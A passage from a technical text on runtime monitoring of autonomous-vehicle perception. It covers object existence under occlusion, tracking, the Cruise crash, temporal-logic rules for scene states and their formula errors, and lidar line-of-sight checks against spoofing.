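| 1 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

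When something hides the object completely, p is 0 and r does not change, because the detector would find nothing whether or not the object was there. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimate of visibility. If a van hides a pedestrian but the program assumes a clear view, r falls to 0.09 within three frames, although the correct value is still 0.99. If the program wrongly assumes that a van hides her, r stays at 0.99 however long the detector fails to find her in the open, and the program never treats her absence as suspicious.

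Visibility is often uncertain because the object's position is uncertain. *Marginal multi-Bernoulli filters* (Williams, 2012) lets the detection probability depend on the object's state, so p becomes an average over the places where the object might be. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the pedestrian is behind the van, where p = 0, and a 40% chance that she is in the open, where p = 0.9. The average is 0.36, and one miss lowers r only from 0.99 to 0.98. The same miss changes the estimate of her position much more, raising the probability that she is behind the van, if she exists, from 60% to 94%.

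Trackers also change r between frames. In Williams's model, an object survives from one frame to the next with a probability that can depend on its position. With a survival probability of 0.99 per frame and ten frames per second, r falls from 0.99 to about 0.60 during five seconds behind a van, even though p = 0 throughout. A solid object can only fail to "survive" by leaving the scene, so its survival probability should be close to 1 in the middle of a road and lower near a doorway or the edge of the view.

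### Where the formula comes from

The formula belongs to a family of tracking methods called integrated probabilistic data association (IPDA). Petersen and Beard (2021) explain in *The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups* that a tracker that receives many false measurements starts many tracks that correspond to no real object. An older method, probabilistic data association, updates a track with all the measurements near its predicted position, weighted by how likely each is to come from the object. IPDA also estimates the probability that the track represents a real object, which the tracker can use to confirm or delete the track.

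The version in *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018) treats existence as a Markov chain, in which the probability for each frame depends only on the frame before, and uses the quantity

δ = P_D P_G (1 − Σ pᵢ/Ωᵢ).

P_D is the detection probability, and P_G is the probability that the object's measurement falls inside the gate, the region around the predicted position that the tracker searches. The sum compares each measurement i in the gate with the density of measurements expected there from other causes. If the gate is empty, the sum is zero and δ = P_D P_G, and this product replaces p in the formula for a miss. An object that swerves out of its gate therefore counts as a miss, even if the detector found it.

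Later trackers also estimate the probability that an object exists. *Pedestrian Tracking by Probabilistic Data Association and Correspondence Embeddings* (2019) predicts and updates this probability for every pedestrian, using a multi-object version of IPDA. *Histogram-Probabilistic Multi-Hypothesis Tracking with Integrated Target Existence* (2025) also updates it with Bayes' rule, but uses the estimated strength of the object's signal instead of a detection or miss.

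These methods discard false tracks, whereas a persistence monitor is meant to catch detector failures. Williams lists three possibilities for a track: the object never existed, it existed but has left, or it is still there. If the system has tracked a pedestrian steadily for several seconds and she had no exit within reach, the first two are already unlikely when the misses begin. A run of misses then probably means the detector is failing, so the monitor should raise an alarm when a tracker would delete the track.

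The formula for a miss does not reflect this conclusion because it treats misses in successive frames as independent. In practice, the cause of a miss, such as a person's unusual posture, is usually still present in the next frame. Suppose that in 2% of cases the detector fails on an object for a whole stretch of frames, and that otherwise it finds the object in each frame with p = 0.9. The probability of three misses in a row is then 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02, or about 0.021, instead of 0.001. Starting from r = 0.99, three misses leave r at about 0.67, compared with 0.09 under independence. Further misses barely lower r, because the odds cannot fall below 99 × 0.02, or about 2 to 1. The 2% is an assumed figure, but any realistic allowance for lasting failures has a similar effect. Before using the formula in a monitor, an engineer would need to measure how long a detector's failures last as well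 as how often they occur.

### Carrying unseen objects forward

A tracker that carries an unseen object forward normally moves it at its last known velocity. It deletes the track when a time limit expires or when r falls below a threshold. Either way, the limit or threshold has to suit very different situations.

If the time limit is too short, the tracker deletes people who are only briefly hidden. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s needs more than three seconds to pass behind a van 5 metres long. With a limit of half a second, the tracker deletes her after she has walked 75 centimetres behind it. The planner then has no entry for her while she is hidden, and the tracker has to estimate her velocity from scratch when she reappears.

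If the limit is too long, objects that have gone stay in the scene state. If one object per second leaves without the tracker recognising its exit, for example through an unmapped doorway, a ten-second limit leaves about ten stale entries, and the vehicle may brake for one of them. Predicted positions also become less accurate. If the pedestrian stops behind the van, her predicted position is 4.5 metres too far along after three seconds. She may then reappear outside the track's gate and receive a new identity while the old track continues beside her.

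The threshold on r avoids part of this problem because it distinguishes hidden objects from visible ones. With a threshold of 0.1 and the independent misses in the table above, the tracker deletes a visible object after three misses but keeps a fully hidden one for as long as its survival probability stays at 1. This only works if the visibility estimate is good. The tracker also deletes a pedestrian who is visible but whom the detector repeatedly misses.

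The time limit also delays the monitor's alarms. If the tracker carries an object forward for half a second without a measurement, the scene state looks normal during that time, and any alarm comes at least half a second late. The delay disappears if the scene state marks each object's latest position as measured or predicted, because the monitor can then count missed detections from the first one.

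### The region a hidden pedestrian may occupy

Carrying a pedestrian forward at constant velocity gives a single predicted position, but she can also stop, turn round or speed up. If she moves at no more than 2 m/s, she can be anywhere within 2 metres of her last position after one second and anywhere within 10 metres after five. The area of this circle grows with the square of the time:

| Time since last detection | Radius at 2 m/s | Area |
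|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 m | 13 m² |
| 3 s | 6 m | 113 m² |
| 5 s | 10 m | 314 m² |

A running pedestrian needs a higher limit. At 5 m/s, the radius after five seconds is 25 metres and the area is almost 2,000 square metres, more than a planner can sensibly avoid on a city street.

Set-based prediction is the formal version of this calculation. Instead of a most likely path, it computes the set of all positions that the object can reach under stated limits on its motion. Sensor data can shrink this set, because the object cannot be in a place where the sensors would have detected it. Let Hₖ be the set of possible positions in frame k, B the disc of radius v_max Δt, and V the area that the sensors observe clearly and find empty in the next frame. Then

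Hₖ₊₁ = (Hₖ ⊕ B) \ V.

The set starts as a disc of radius ε around the object's last reported position. The operation ⊕ extends it by the distance the object can cover in one frame, and the backslash removes the area V. If a pedestrian is behind a van and the sensors cover every way out, her set grows until it fills the hidden area. The full radius of 10 metres applies only if the sensors cannot rule out any area.

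This gives a strict test for persistence. If the set of the pedestrian's possible positions becomes empty, at least one assumption must be wrong. The detector may have missed her in V, she may have moved faster than v_max, she may have gone through a door missing from the map, or the earlier detection may have been false. The test does not identify which of these happened. An engineer should include a place in V only if the detector would almost certainly have found a person there. With p = 0.9, removing every observed place after a single frame would wrongly exclude a visible pedestrian one time in ten.

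### What flicker checks and recent trackers achieve

Simple checks on disappearing objects can be accurate without a model of visibility. Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, wrote short programs that flag suspicious outputs from a neural network. One, called flicker, looks for an object that vanishes and soon returns. Another, called appear, looks for an object that is present only briefly. A third, multibox, looks for several boxes crowded onto one object. Kang and colleagues took 50 random cases that each program had flagged and checked by hand whether the network had really made a mistake:

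| Check | Flagged cases with an error in the network's output | Including errors in matching objects between frames |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | 96% | 100% |
| Appear | 88% | 100% |
| Multibox | 100% | not applicable |

In the remaining flicker and appear cases, the network's output was correct, and the error was in the function that matched boxes belonging to the same object. Even a carefully written check can therefore report an identity mistake as a disappearance. The sample of 50 also leaves some uncertainty, because a check with a true precision of 94% would produce 50 correct alarms in a row about one time in twenty.

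These figures measure precision, so they don't show how many disappearances the checks missed. The flicker check can flag a gap only after the object reappears, which makes it better suited to offline monitoring than online. If the detector loses a pedestrian permanently, the check never raises an alarm.

Current perception systems still have difficulty following objects through gaps. Sathyam and Li list recognising hidden road users and reasoning about object permanence among the abilities that large perception models for driving need. *WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) tested a hard version of the task by inserting about 670 computer models of unfamiliar objects into real driving recordings from Waymo. The resulting dataset contains 980 tracks of unknown objects in 21,300 images from five cameras. The inserted objects never move, but the car and the surrounding traffic do, so objects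 pass behind one another and from one camera's view into the next.

Mohan and colleagues found that current methods have substantial trouble locating unknown objects and keeping their identities consistent over time and between cameras. Stationary objects should be the easiest case for persistence, because their positions on the map do not change. But part of the difficulty is recognising unfamiliar objects at all, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary cars and pedestrians, which detectors have had plenty of training on. The benchmark's tasks separate tracking in one camera from tracking across several, but they do not isolate the effect of occlusion.

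### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the lane of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet. A root cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, released by Cruise (2024) in partly redacted form, reconstructs what the car's software registered. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined that analysis with other material from the company's investigation. The times below come from these two sources.

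| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | What the software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | the woman is on the pavement | a pedestrian, detected by lidar |
| −2.9 | the Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | a pedestrian, still on the same track |
| from about −2.0 | the Nissan carries her, then she falls | a pedestrian only intermittently |
| −0.78 | she lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | no braking command yet |
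| −0.3 | the car closes in | the last correct classification |
| −0.25 | the car starts to brake and steer right | occupied space ahead |
| 0 | the car hits her at 18.6 mph | a collision, wrongly located at the side |
| 1.78 | the car stops | an unfinished pull-over |
| 1.83 | the car moves off and drags her | a pull-over manoeuvre |
| 3.8 | the left front wheel spins | a loss of traction |
| 8.8 | the car stops for good | a degraded state caused by wheel slip |

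The perception system tracked the woman almost perfectly until the Nissan hit her. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the planning software did not account for possible collisions between two other road users. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". He replies in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that it is quite foreseeable for a crash to throw a pedestrian into another lane.

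A persistence check could have reacted to her broken track before the second impact, but it would have had little time. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only if it had sent a braking command by the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Her track became unreliable more than a second earlier, but she was still detected intermittently, so a monitor that waited for several consecutive misses might have kept restarting its count. A monitor that assumed she could move no faster than 2 m/s would also have searched the wrong area. The Nissan carried her for about 1.7 seconds. A car at 21.7 mph covers about 17 metres in that time, but the monitor would have allowed for only about 3.5 metres.

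After the impact, the decisive error was in the Cruise software's estimate of her position. The software used the latest track to determine which side of the car had been hit. Just before contact, the lidar sensors that supplied this track had only her raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. Koopman attributes this limited view largely to the car's own body. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not classify the spot as a suitable place to stop.

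The wide-angle camera on the left side recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a monitor that checks only for broken components would not have raised an alert.

Koopman describes the car's behaviour as consistent with "forgetting" the pedestrian, and he recommends that vehicles account for vulnerable people whom the tracker has dropped. However, Exponent concluded that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the second movement, because the collision software treated every non-vehicle object as a pedestrian. Merely continuing to track her as a pedestrian at the reported position, beside the car, would therefore have led to the same pull-over.

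Tracking a set of possible positions would have handled the uncertainty better. If the person's assumed maximum speed had allowed for the throw, the set would have included the space under the car. The lidar could not observe that space, so the software could not have ruled it out. A rule against moving while a person might be there would have kept the car where it was. The rule would also immobilise cars after harmless bumps until someone had checked underneath, and Koopman notes that Cruise was under considerable public pressure not to block traffic lanes. Cruise chose to update the collision detection software, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covers 950 vehicle systems, states that a car with the update would have remained stationary.

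## Writing the checks in temporal and spatial logic

A monitor needs an exact version of a rule such as "a pedestrian may not vanish in plain view". The English sentence does not specify how confident the earlier detection must be, how many frames the pedestrian may be missing, or what counts as hiding the pedestrian. Engineers can define these details in ordinary code, or they can write the rule in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time. With a temporal logic, one program can check any formula, so a new rule does not need a new program.

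### Why signal temporal logic falls short

Engineers who monitor control systems often use signal temporal logic (STL), which states conditions on numbers that vary over time. For example, the formula

□[0,10] (d > 2)

requires the distance d to the vehicle ahead to stay above 2 metres for the next ten seconds. It works because there is always one value of d.

A scene state has no such fixed list of numbers. In the earlier six-frame KITTI example, the detector reports 4, 3, 3, 5, 2 and 3 objects. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues note in *PerceMon* (2021) that an engineer can reserve signals for a fixed number of objects but cannot build an STL monitor that handles arbitrarily many. STL also cannot compare an object's box in one frame with its box in another, which a check for jumps requires.

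### From time operators to boxes

The logics that replace STL for this purpose start from a few operators, which a monitor evaluates at some frame i:

| Operator | Condition at frame i |
|---|---|
| □φ (always) | φ holds in frame i and in every later frame |
| ◇φ (eventually) | φ holds in frame i or in some later frame |
| ○φ (next) | φ holds in frame i + 1 |
| ⊙φ (previous) | φ holds in frame i − 1 |
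| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds in frame i or later, and φ holds in every frame from i until then |

A recording has no frame before its first or after its last, so the ordinary "previous" operator is false at the first frame and the ordinary "next" operator is false at the last. When a missing frame should not count as an error, engineers use "weak" versions of these operators, which are true at those frames.

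Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues published in 2018, also lets formulas refer to individual objects. The quantifier ∀id means "for every object in the current frame" and ∃id means "for at least one object in the current frame". C(id) is the object's class, and P(id) is the detector's confidence in it. A formula can also store, or freeze, the current frame in a variable x. Later parts of the formula can use τ − x, the time since that frame, or F − x, the number of frames since then. ∀id@x selects each object and freezes its attributes as they were in frame x.

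With these additions, a formula can compare an object with its earlier self. The following rule, a simplified form of a requirement by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, forbids an object's confidence to fall by more than a tenth within two seconds:

□ ∀Id₁@x. □ ∀Id₂. ((Id₂ = Id₁ ∧ τ − x ≤ 2) ⇒ P(Id₂) ≥ 0.9 × P(Id₁))

Id₁ is the object in frame x, and Id₂ is the object with the same identity in a later frame. In the KITTI example, the cyclist with identity 2 breaks the rule in the second frame, where its confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.57, below the required minimum of 0.675.

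TQTL can compare confidences and classes, but it has no operations on boxes. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) adds them by combining TQTL with an older spatial logic. STPL treats each box as a set of points, σ(id). A formula can take the intersection σ(Id₁) ⊓ σ(Id₂), the union or the complement of such sets, test whether the result is empty, and measure its area.

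Time operators also have spatial versions. The spatial "always" returns the region that an object's box covers in every frame of an interval, and the spatial "eventually" returns the region it covers in at least one frame. In the first four KITTI frames, the left and right edges of car 1's box are at x = 58–220, 61–217, 58–220 and 56–216 pixels. The spatial "always" returns a region from x = 61 to 216, so the car passes a rule that its boxes must share some region across all four frames.

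### Requirement 15

STPL's Requirement 15 is a persistence rule for camera images. If the system detects an object with high confidence, far from the image border, and the object is missing from the next frame, another object must have hidden it. The formula is

□ ∀Id₁@x. ((high ∧ far ∧ ○gone) ⇒ occluded)

and its four parts have these meanings:

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| high | the confidence in object Id₁ exceeds a threshold |
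| far | its box keeps set distances from the borders of the image |
| gone | ∀Id₂. (Id₂ ≠ Id₁), so no object in the frame has its identity |
| occluded | its box meets the box of another object Id₃, either in the current frame or when one of the two boxes comes from the next frame |

The operator ○ moves the test for "gone" to the next frame, while "high" and "far" apply to the current one. The last part uses two frames because, in the frame before a moving van hides the pedestrian, the van may not yet touch her box. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also give a simpler version of "occluded", which only requires the centres of the two boxes to be close together, and they describe it as less realistic.

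The rule accepts only two reasons for absence, a nearby border and an occluding object. Its occlusion test is permissive because a box in an image has no depth. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of a parked van, so that her box lies inside the van's. If the detector loses her, the formula accepts the van as the occluder although it stands behind her. An engineer with 3D positions could prevent this error by also requiring Id₃ to be nearer to the sensor than Id₁.

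Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied the formula to the human-made labels in KITTI's tracking benchmark, which mark how much of each object is hidden. They looked for objects whose "largely occluded" label was inconsistent with the other labels, and found such cases in 17 of the 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the tool flagged three frames, each with a car whose label had just changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded". The check took less than two seconds.

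In the study, the flagged labels are counted as errors, but failing the formula does not prove a label wrong. If a car is hidden by a hedge or wall that has no box of its own, the formula finds no occluder and fails on a correct label. The study also tested finished labels offline, so it provides no evidence of how often a running detector would break the rule or how many of the resulting alarms would be false.

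The formula passes on the six-frame example because every object there counts as close to the border, so "far" is never true and the rule never applies. Reporting only "pass" would hide this, so the monitor should also count how often the conditions before the arrow were true.

### A pedestrian who seems to jump

The same six frames contain an error that a simple overlap check can find. These are some of the boxes in the first two frames, in pixels:

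| Frame | Identity | Class | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | car | 58–220 | 151–287 |
| 0 | 3 | pedestrian | 522–632 | 130–377 |
| 0 | 4 | pedestrian | 861–954 | 133–329 |
| 1 | 1 | car | 61–217 | 152–283 |
| 1 | 3 | pedestrian | 877–972 | 136–330 |

A gap of 245 pixels separates the two boxes with identity 3, and the centre of the box moves about 348 pixels in 0.04 seconds. If the pedestrian is 1.7 metres tall, the height of the first box gives a scale of about 7 millimetres per pixel. The jump is then roughly 2.4 metres, which implies a speed of about 60 m/s. The 0.04-second interval assumes 25 frames per second, but even at 10 frames per second the speed would be 24 m/s, twice that of the fastest sprinters.

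An identity switch explains the numbers much better than a sudden turn of the camera, which would have shifted everything in the image, including the box of car 1, which stays centred at x = 139. The box of pedestrian 4 in frame 0 covers 81% of the box of pedestrian 3 in frame 1, and the detector's confidence is 0.64 for both. The pedestrian on the right has hardly moved but now has the number of the detection at x = 522–632, which has dropped out of the list.

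Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned these identities by hand and note that some objects are not tracked correctly. In one example, however, they treat this jump as a pedestrian shifting to the right in the image, which they attribute to the camera's motion. Camera motion could explain the 16 to 18 pixels that the right-hand pedestrian's box actually moved, but not the 348-pixel jump.

An alarm would be correct here because the scene state contains an error, but the message "pedestrian 3 moved too fast" would be misleading. After a failed overlap check, the monitor should search the previous frame for a different identity whose box matches the new position. Hekmatnejad and colleagues similarly suggest that, when trackers are unreliable, objects be matched by overlapping boxes and equal classes instead of by number. With this matching, the right-hand pedestrian passes the check.

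The lost detection lay entirely inside a cyclist's box, so Requirement 15 would accept the cyclist as its occluder if the border condition were met. It may also have been the cyclist, detected a second time as a pedestrian. The boxes alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

### Checking formulas online with PerceMon

PerceMon, a tool by Balakrishnan and colleagues, checks formulas while the perception system runs. Its language, Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL), extends TQTL with operations on boxes, much as STPL does. Before it starts, the tool works out how many past frames a formula needs (its history) and how many later frames (its horizon), then keeps a buffer just large enough to cover both. As each new frame replaces the oldest in the buffer, the tool evaluates the formula at a frame for which all the required past and later frames are available.

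PerceMon has to wait for later frames before it can evaluate a formula with a horizon. An unbounded "always" or "eventually" over the future has no finite horizon, so an online monitor rechecks the part inside the "always" at each frame.

Balakrishnan and colleagues connected PerceMon to the driving simulator CARLA, the object detector YOLO and the tracker DeepSORT. In one scenario, a cyclist crosses a badly lit road after sunset. In the other, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. The tool monitored two rules:

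- **Consistent detections.** An object with a confidence above 0.8 that is far from the image border must also have been in the previous frame, with a confidence above 0.7.
- **Smooth trajectories.** An object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30% of its current area.

Both rules use one past frame and no later ones, so their answers come without a waiting period. However, the first rule tests for sudden appearances, not disappearances, so like the flicker check of Kang and colleagues, it can flag a gap only after the object returns. It also fails when the detector first reports a pedestrian with high confidence as she steps out from behind a van, which is a correct detection. To catch a disappearance at the first empty frame, the formula has to start from the objects in the previous frame:

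⊙ ∀Id₁@x. ((P(Id₁) > 0.8 ∧ far) ⇒ ○ ∃Id₂. (Id₂ = Id₁))

The formula uses ⊙ to select objects in the previous frame and ○ to check whether they are present in the current frame. In a practical version, the condition after the arrow would also hold if an object is occluded.

The experiments measured only computing time. Balakrishnan and colleagues added passive vehicles to the scenes to increase the number of objects:

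| Average number of objects | Consistent detections | Smooth trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.0073 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

At ten frames per second, the monitor has 100 milliseconds per frame, and the slowest of these checks uses less than 1% of that. Both rules compare pairs of objects, so doubling the number of objects should roughly quadruple the work. Going from 5 to 10 objects instead multiplied the time by 39 for the first rule and 27 for the second. Three measurements per rule are too few to explain this growth or to estimate the time for a junction with 50 road users.

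### An overlap formula that almost never fails

The formula that Balakrishnan and colleagues print for smooth trajectories does not match their English description. With "overlap" standing for the 30% condition, it is

∀Id₁@f₁. ⊙ ∃Id₂@f₂. (Id₁ = Id₂ ⇒ overlap)

An implication A ⇒ B is true whenever A is false. The condition Id₁ = Id₂ is false for any two different objects, and an existential (∃) statement is true if the implication holds for at least one object. Any other object in the previous frame therefore makes the existential statement true.

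In the KITTI example, the formula accepts the jump of identity 3. The monitor selects pedestrian 3 in frame 1 and looks for a suitable Id₂ in frame 0. Car 1 qualifies because 3 = 1 is false, which makes the implication true, so the monitor never has to compare pedestrian 3's two boxes.

Replacing the implication with "and" (∧) makes the comparison effective, but the formula then also requires every object to have been in the previous frame, so each new arrival breaks it. The better repair keeps the implication and replaces ∃ with ∀:

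∀Id₁@f₁. ⊙ ∀Id₂@f₂. (Id₁ = Id₂ ⇒ overlap)

Under this version, every object in the previous frame with the same identity must overlap the current box. A new arrival has no such object and passes. In the first frame of a recording, ⊙ must be the weak version. Three small test cases separate the formulas:

| Formula | Identity 3 jumps, other objects present | An object jumps, no other object present | A new object joins others |
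|---|---|---|---|
| ∃ with ⇒ (as printed) | passes | fails | passes |
| ∃ with ∧ | fails | fails | fails |
| ∀ with ⇒ | fails | fails | passes |

The mistake may be only in the paper and not in the tool's code. The experiments could not have shown whether the code has it too, because they recorded how long the checks took, not their results. A test with a single object would also have missed it, because the printed formula is correct in that case.

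Such slips are easy to make. Hekmatnejad and colleagues print the same combination of ∃ and ⇒ in a template for matching objects by identity, although their own overlap requirement uses ∀. That requirement is about cars in its English version, while its formula applies to objects of every class. Another of their formulas is meant to find a car whose confidence will exceed 0.9 within 1.5 seconds:

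∃id@x. (C(id) = car ∧ ◇(τ − x ≤ 1.5 ∧ P(id) > 0.9))

Under the definitions in the same paper, id@x freezes the car's attributes, so P(id) remains the confidence in frame x even where the formula refers to later frames. The formula therefore tests the car's present confidence. Adding a second variable for the later detection, as in the confidence rule above, corrects the formula.

A precise formal specification can still be wrong, so an engineer should run each formula on short, hand-made sequences before using it. For every condition, there should be at least one sequence that is meant to pass and one that is meant to fail. The sequences should include several objects, an arrival, a departure and an empty frame.

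### The cost of expressiveness

If a frame has n objects and a formula uses k object variables at the same time, the monitor may have to try nᵏ combinations. For 30 objects, that means 900 combinations with two variables, 27,000 with three and 810,000 with four. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' formulas use up to four or five variables. Often two of the variables must have the same identity, so a program that looks up the matching object directly can skip most combinations.

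Frozen variables add to the cost because the monitor has to evaluate the rest of the formula separately for each frame it might freeze. For an offline recording of N frames, the upper bound that Hekmatnejad and colleagues derive is proportional to

nᵏ × v × |φ| × N²

where v is the number of frozen time variables and |φ| is the length of the formula. Further factors depend on the resolution of the spatial regions and the length of the time windows. Ten minutes at ten frames per second gives 6,000 frames, so N² is 36 million. An online monitor such as PerceMon avoids this growth by keeping a fixed number of frames.

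The bound holds only for formulas in which no variable from one freeze appears inside the scope of another. Without this restriction, checking an STPL formula is PSPACE-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known. One of the STPL requirements is that an object that leaves the image on the right may return only from the right during the next second. This requirement breaks the restriction because its formula refers to the object in two frozen frames at once.

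Repeated spatial operations such as intersection and complement can cut a region into many pieces. If the program stores these as a plain list of rectangles, their number can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose storing regions in quadtrees instead, which divide the image into ever smaller squares down to a fixed resolution. This keeps the growth polynomial, but the fixed resolution makes the region's edges less exact.

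### Replacing objects with embeddings

All these formulas depend on a detector and a tracker to supply the objects. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, remove that dependence. Their Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) uses an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a long vector called an embedding. Images of similar scenes usually receive similar vectors. To define a condition such as "the gripper is not holding the object", an engineer supplies one or more reference images. The condition holds in a new frame with embedding z if

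min d(z, z_g) ≤ ε

where d is a distance, the minimum runs over the embeddings z_g of the reference images, and ε is a threshold chosen with labelled recordings. Formulas combine such conditions with "not", "and" and "until", from which "always" and "eventually" follow. In one example, the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. The rule "always not holding" passes for three frames and fails in the fourth, where the gripper has grasped the object.

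Kapoor and colleagues compared the results with known states in simulation, and with gripper readings and manual labels for real robots. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1:

| Test | ETL | Other monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car reaching a goal | 0.85 | none tested |
| Three simulated robot-arm tasks, average | 0.82 | 0.79 and 0.75 |
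| Five real robot-arm recordings, average | 0.81 | 0.39 |

ETL's advantage in the second row is small because the other monitors there also use embeddings. The other monitor in the last row is Qwen2-VL-2B, a small general-purpose model that answers questions about images. ETL also identified the correct order of steps in four of the five real recordings, compared with two for Qwen2-VL-2B.

A further test on real recordings shows how such a score can mislead. The monitor had to recognise when the gripper holds an object and when it has released it. The "released" condition had 100% recall, 16.2% precision and 16.3% agreement with the true state, which is possible only if the condition was true in almost every frame. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go, and add that the monitor still found the correct order, holding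 and then releasing, in every recording. This perfect score for order is weak evidence, because they had selected recordings in which a release follows a grasp, and a "released" condition that is nearly always true satisfies that order as soon as the gripper holds anything.

With ETL, an engineer can add a new concept by supplying a picture instead of training a detector. But ETL has no quantifiers over objects, no object identities and no bounding boxes, so it cannot express the rule that a particular pedestrian must still exist or that two cars must not overlap. A large distance in the embedding space also has no fixed physical meaning. A violated ETL rule shows that the image no longer resembles the references, which may have happened because the robot dropped something, the light changed or the encoder does not separate the two situations. ETL is suited to checking whether a robot is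 carrying out its task, but a monitor for impossible scene states still needs a list of objects to check.

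## Checking objects against lines of sight, including under attack

Temporal-logic rules only check the scene state for consistency with itself, so a ghost van that moves smoothly along an empty road breaks none of them. Raw lidar data can reveal the error because light travels in straight lines and opaque bodies stop it. If laser pulses pass through the van's reported position and return from the road behind it, no solid van can be there.

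The line-of-sight constraint links the scene to the sensor, so unlike a limit on speed or acceleration, it can rule out a physically possible scene. A monitor can test it on a single frame, so tracking errors do not affect the result.

### Three checks from one constraint

A lidar sends out a pulse in a known direction and measures the distance r to the surface that reflects it. The pulse's path up to r must be free, and the lidar has no information about anything beyond r. Suppose the perception system reports a solid object, and the pulse's path would enter the object's box at distance r_in and leave it at r_out. There are four possible results:

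| Measured distance | What follows for the reported object |
|---|---|
| r < r_in | nothing, because a nearer surface blocks the view |
| between r_in and r_out | the pulse hit something inside the box |
| r > r_out | the pulse passed right through the box |
| no return | nothing, because the pulse may have met open sky or a surface that reflected too little light |

Three checks follow:

- Few pulses should pass through the box of a solid object and return from behind it.
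- A solid object should cast a shadow, meaning a region behind it from which the lidar receives no returns.
- Space that pulses have crossed should contain no object.

None of these checks can require a perfect result, because even a correct box contains some free space. The box is larger than the object inside it, and pulses pass under a car, over its bonnet and through its windows.

The shadow check also works in reverse. A shadow with no reported object in front of it suggests that the detector has missed something. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, searched lidar data for these shadows, which appear as empty regions, and used them to locate obstacles hidden from the detector. This method could reveal a pedestrian the detector has missed in every frame.

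### How long a shadow should be

Suppose a lidar stands at height H above flat ground, and the far side of an object of height h is at distance d. The lowest pulse that clears the object drops by H − h over the distance d, so it reaches the ground at distance dH/(H − h). The shadow on the ground therefore has the length

l = dh / (H − h).

With the lidar at 2 metres and the far side of a 1.5-metre-high car at 8 metres, l is 8 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 24 metres. The lidar should receive no ground returns from directly behind the car until 32 metres. Other objects at the same distance cast very different shadows:

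| Object | Height | Shadow length | Length if the object is 10 cm lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1.0 m | 8 m | 6.5 m |
| Car | 1.5 m | 24 m | 18.7 m |
| Adult | 1.7 m | 45 m | 32 m |
| Van | 2.2 m | no end | no end |

A small error in height moves the far end of the shadow by many metres, so the ground just behind the object provides the most reliable evidence.

That evidence weakens quickly with distance. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, counted the returns in KITTI, the driving dataset used in earlier examples. The last column below scales their count for clear road to a strip 0.6 metres wide and 2 metres long, roughly the start of a pedestrian's shadow:

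| Distance | Returns in a car's box | Returns in a pedestrian's box | Returns from 2 × 2 m of clear road | Returns missing behind a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 | 859 | 258 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 | 288 | 86 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 | 103 | 31 |
| 45–50 m | 36 | 16 | 10 | 3 |

At 8 metres, a missing shadow means hundreds of returns where there should be none, but at 48 metres it means only about three. If returns varied independently around that average, the strip would be empty by chance about 5% of the time even with no pedestrian there.

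### CARLO and Shadow-Catcher

Researchers first developed these checks against lidar spoofing, in which false laser signals add points to the sensor data and make the detector report an object that does not exist. The early tests placed a fake object 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car and assumed that an attacker could add at most 200 points. A real car at that distance produces about 2,000 points. If a fake car has 200, about 1,800 pulses pass through it, and many of them reflect off the road behind it.

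Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor called CARLO on this difference. Its free-space check divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates the share that pulses have crossed. This share separated real from fake vehicles clearly, even when the detector drew the boxes slightly wrong, but the calculation took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle. The penetration check takes only 5 milliseconds. It considers all returns in the cone of directions that the box covers and calculates

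g = N_behind / (N_front + N_inside + N_behind).

Ground returns make it harder to separate real vehicles from fake ones by g. CARLO therefore uses g to classify the clear cases and calculates free space only for the rest, which brings the average time to 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

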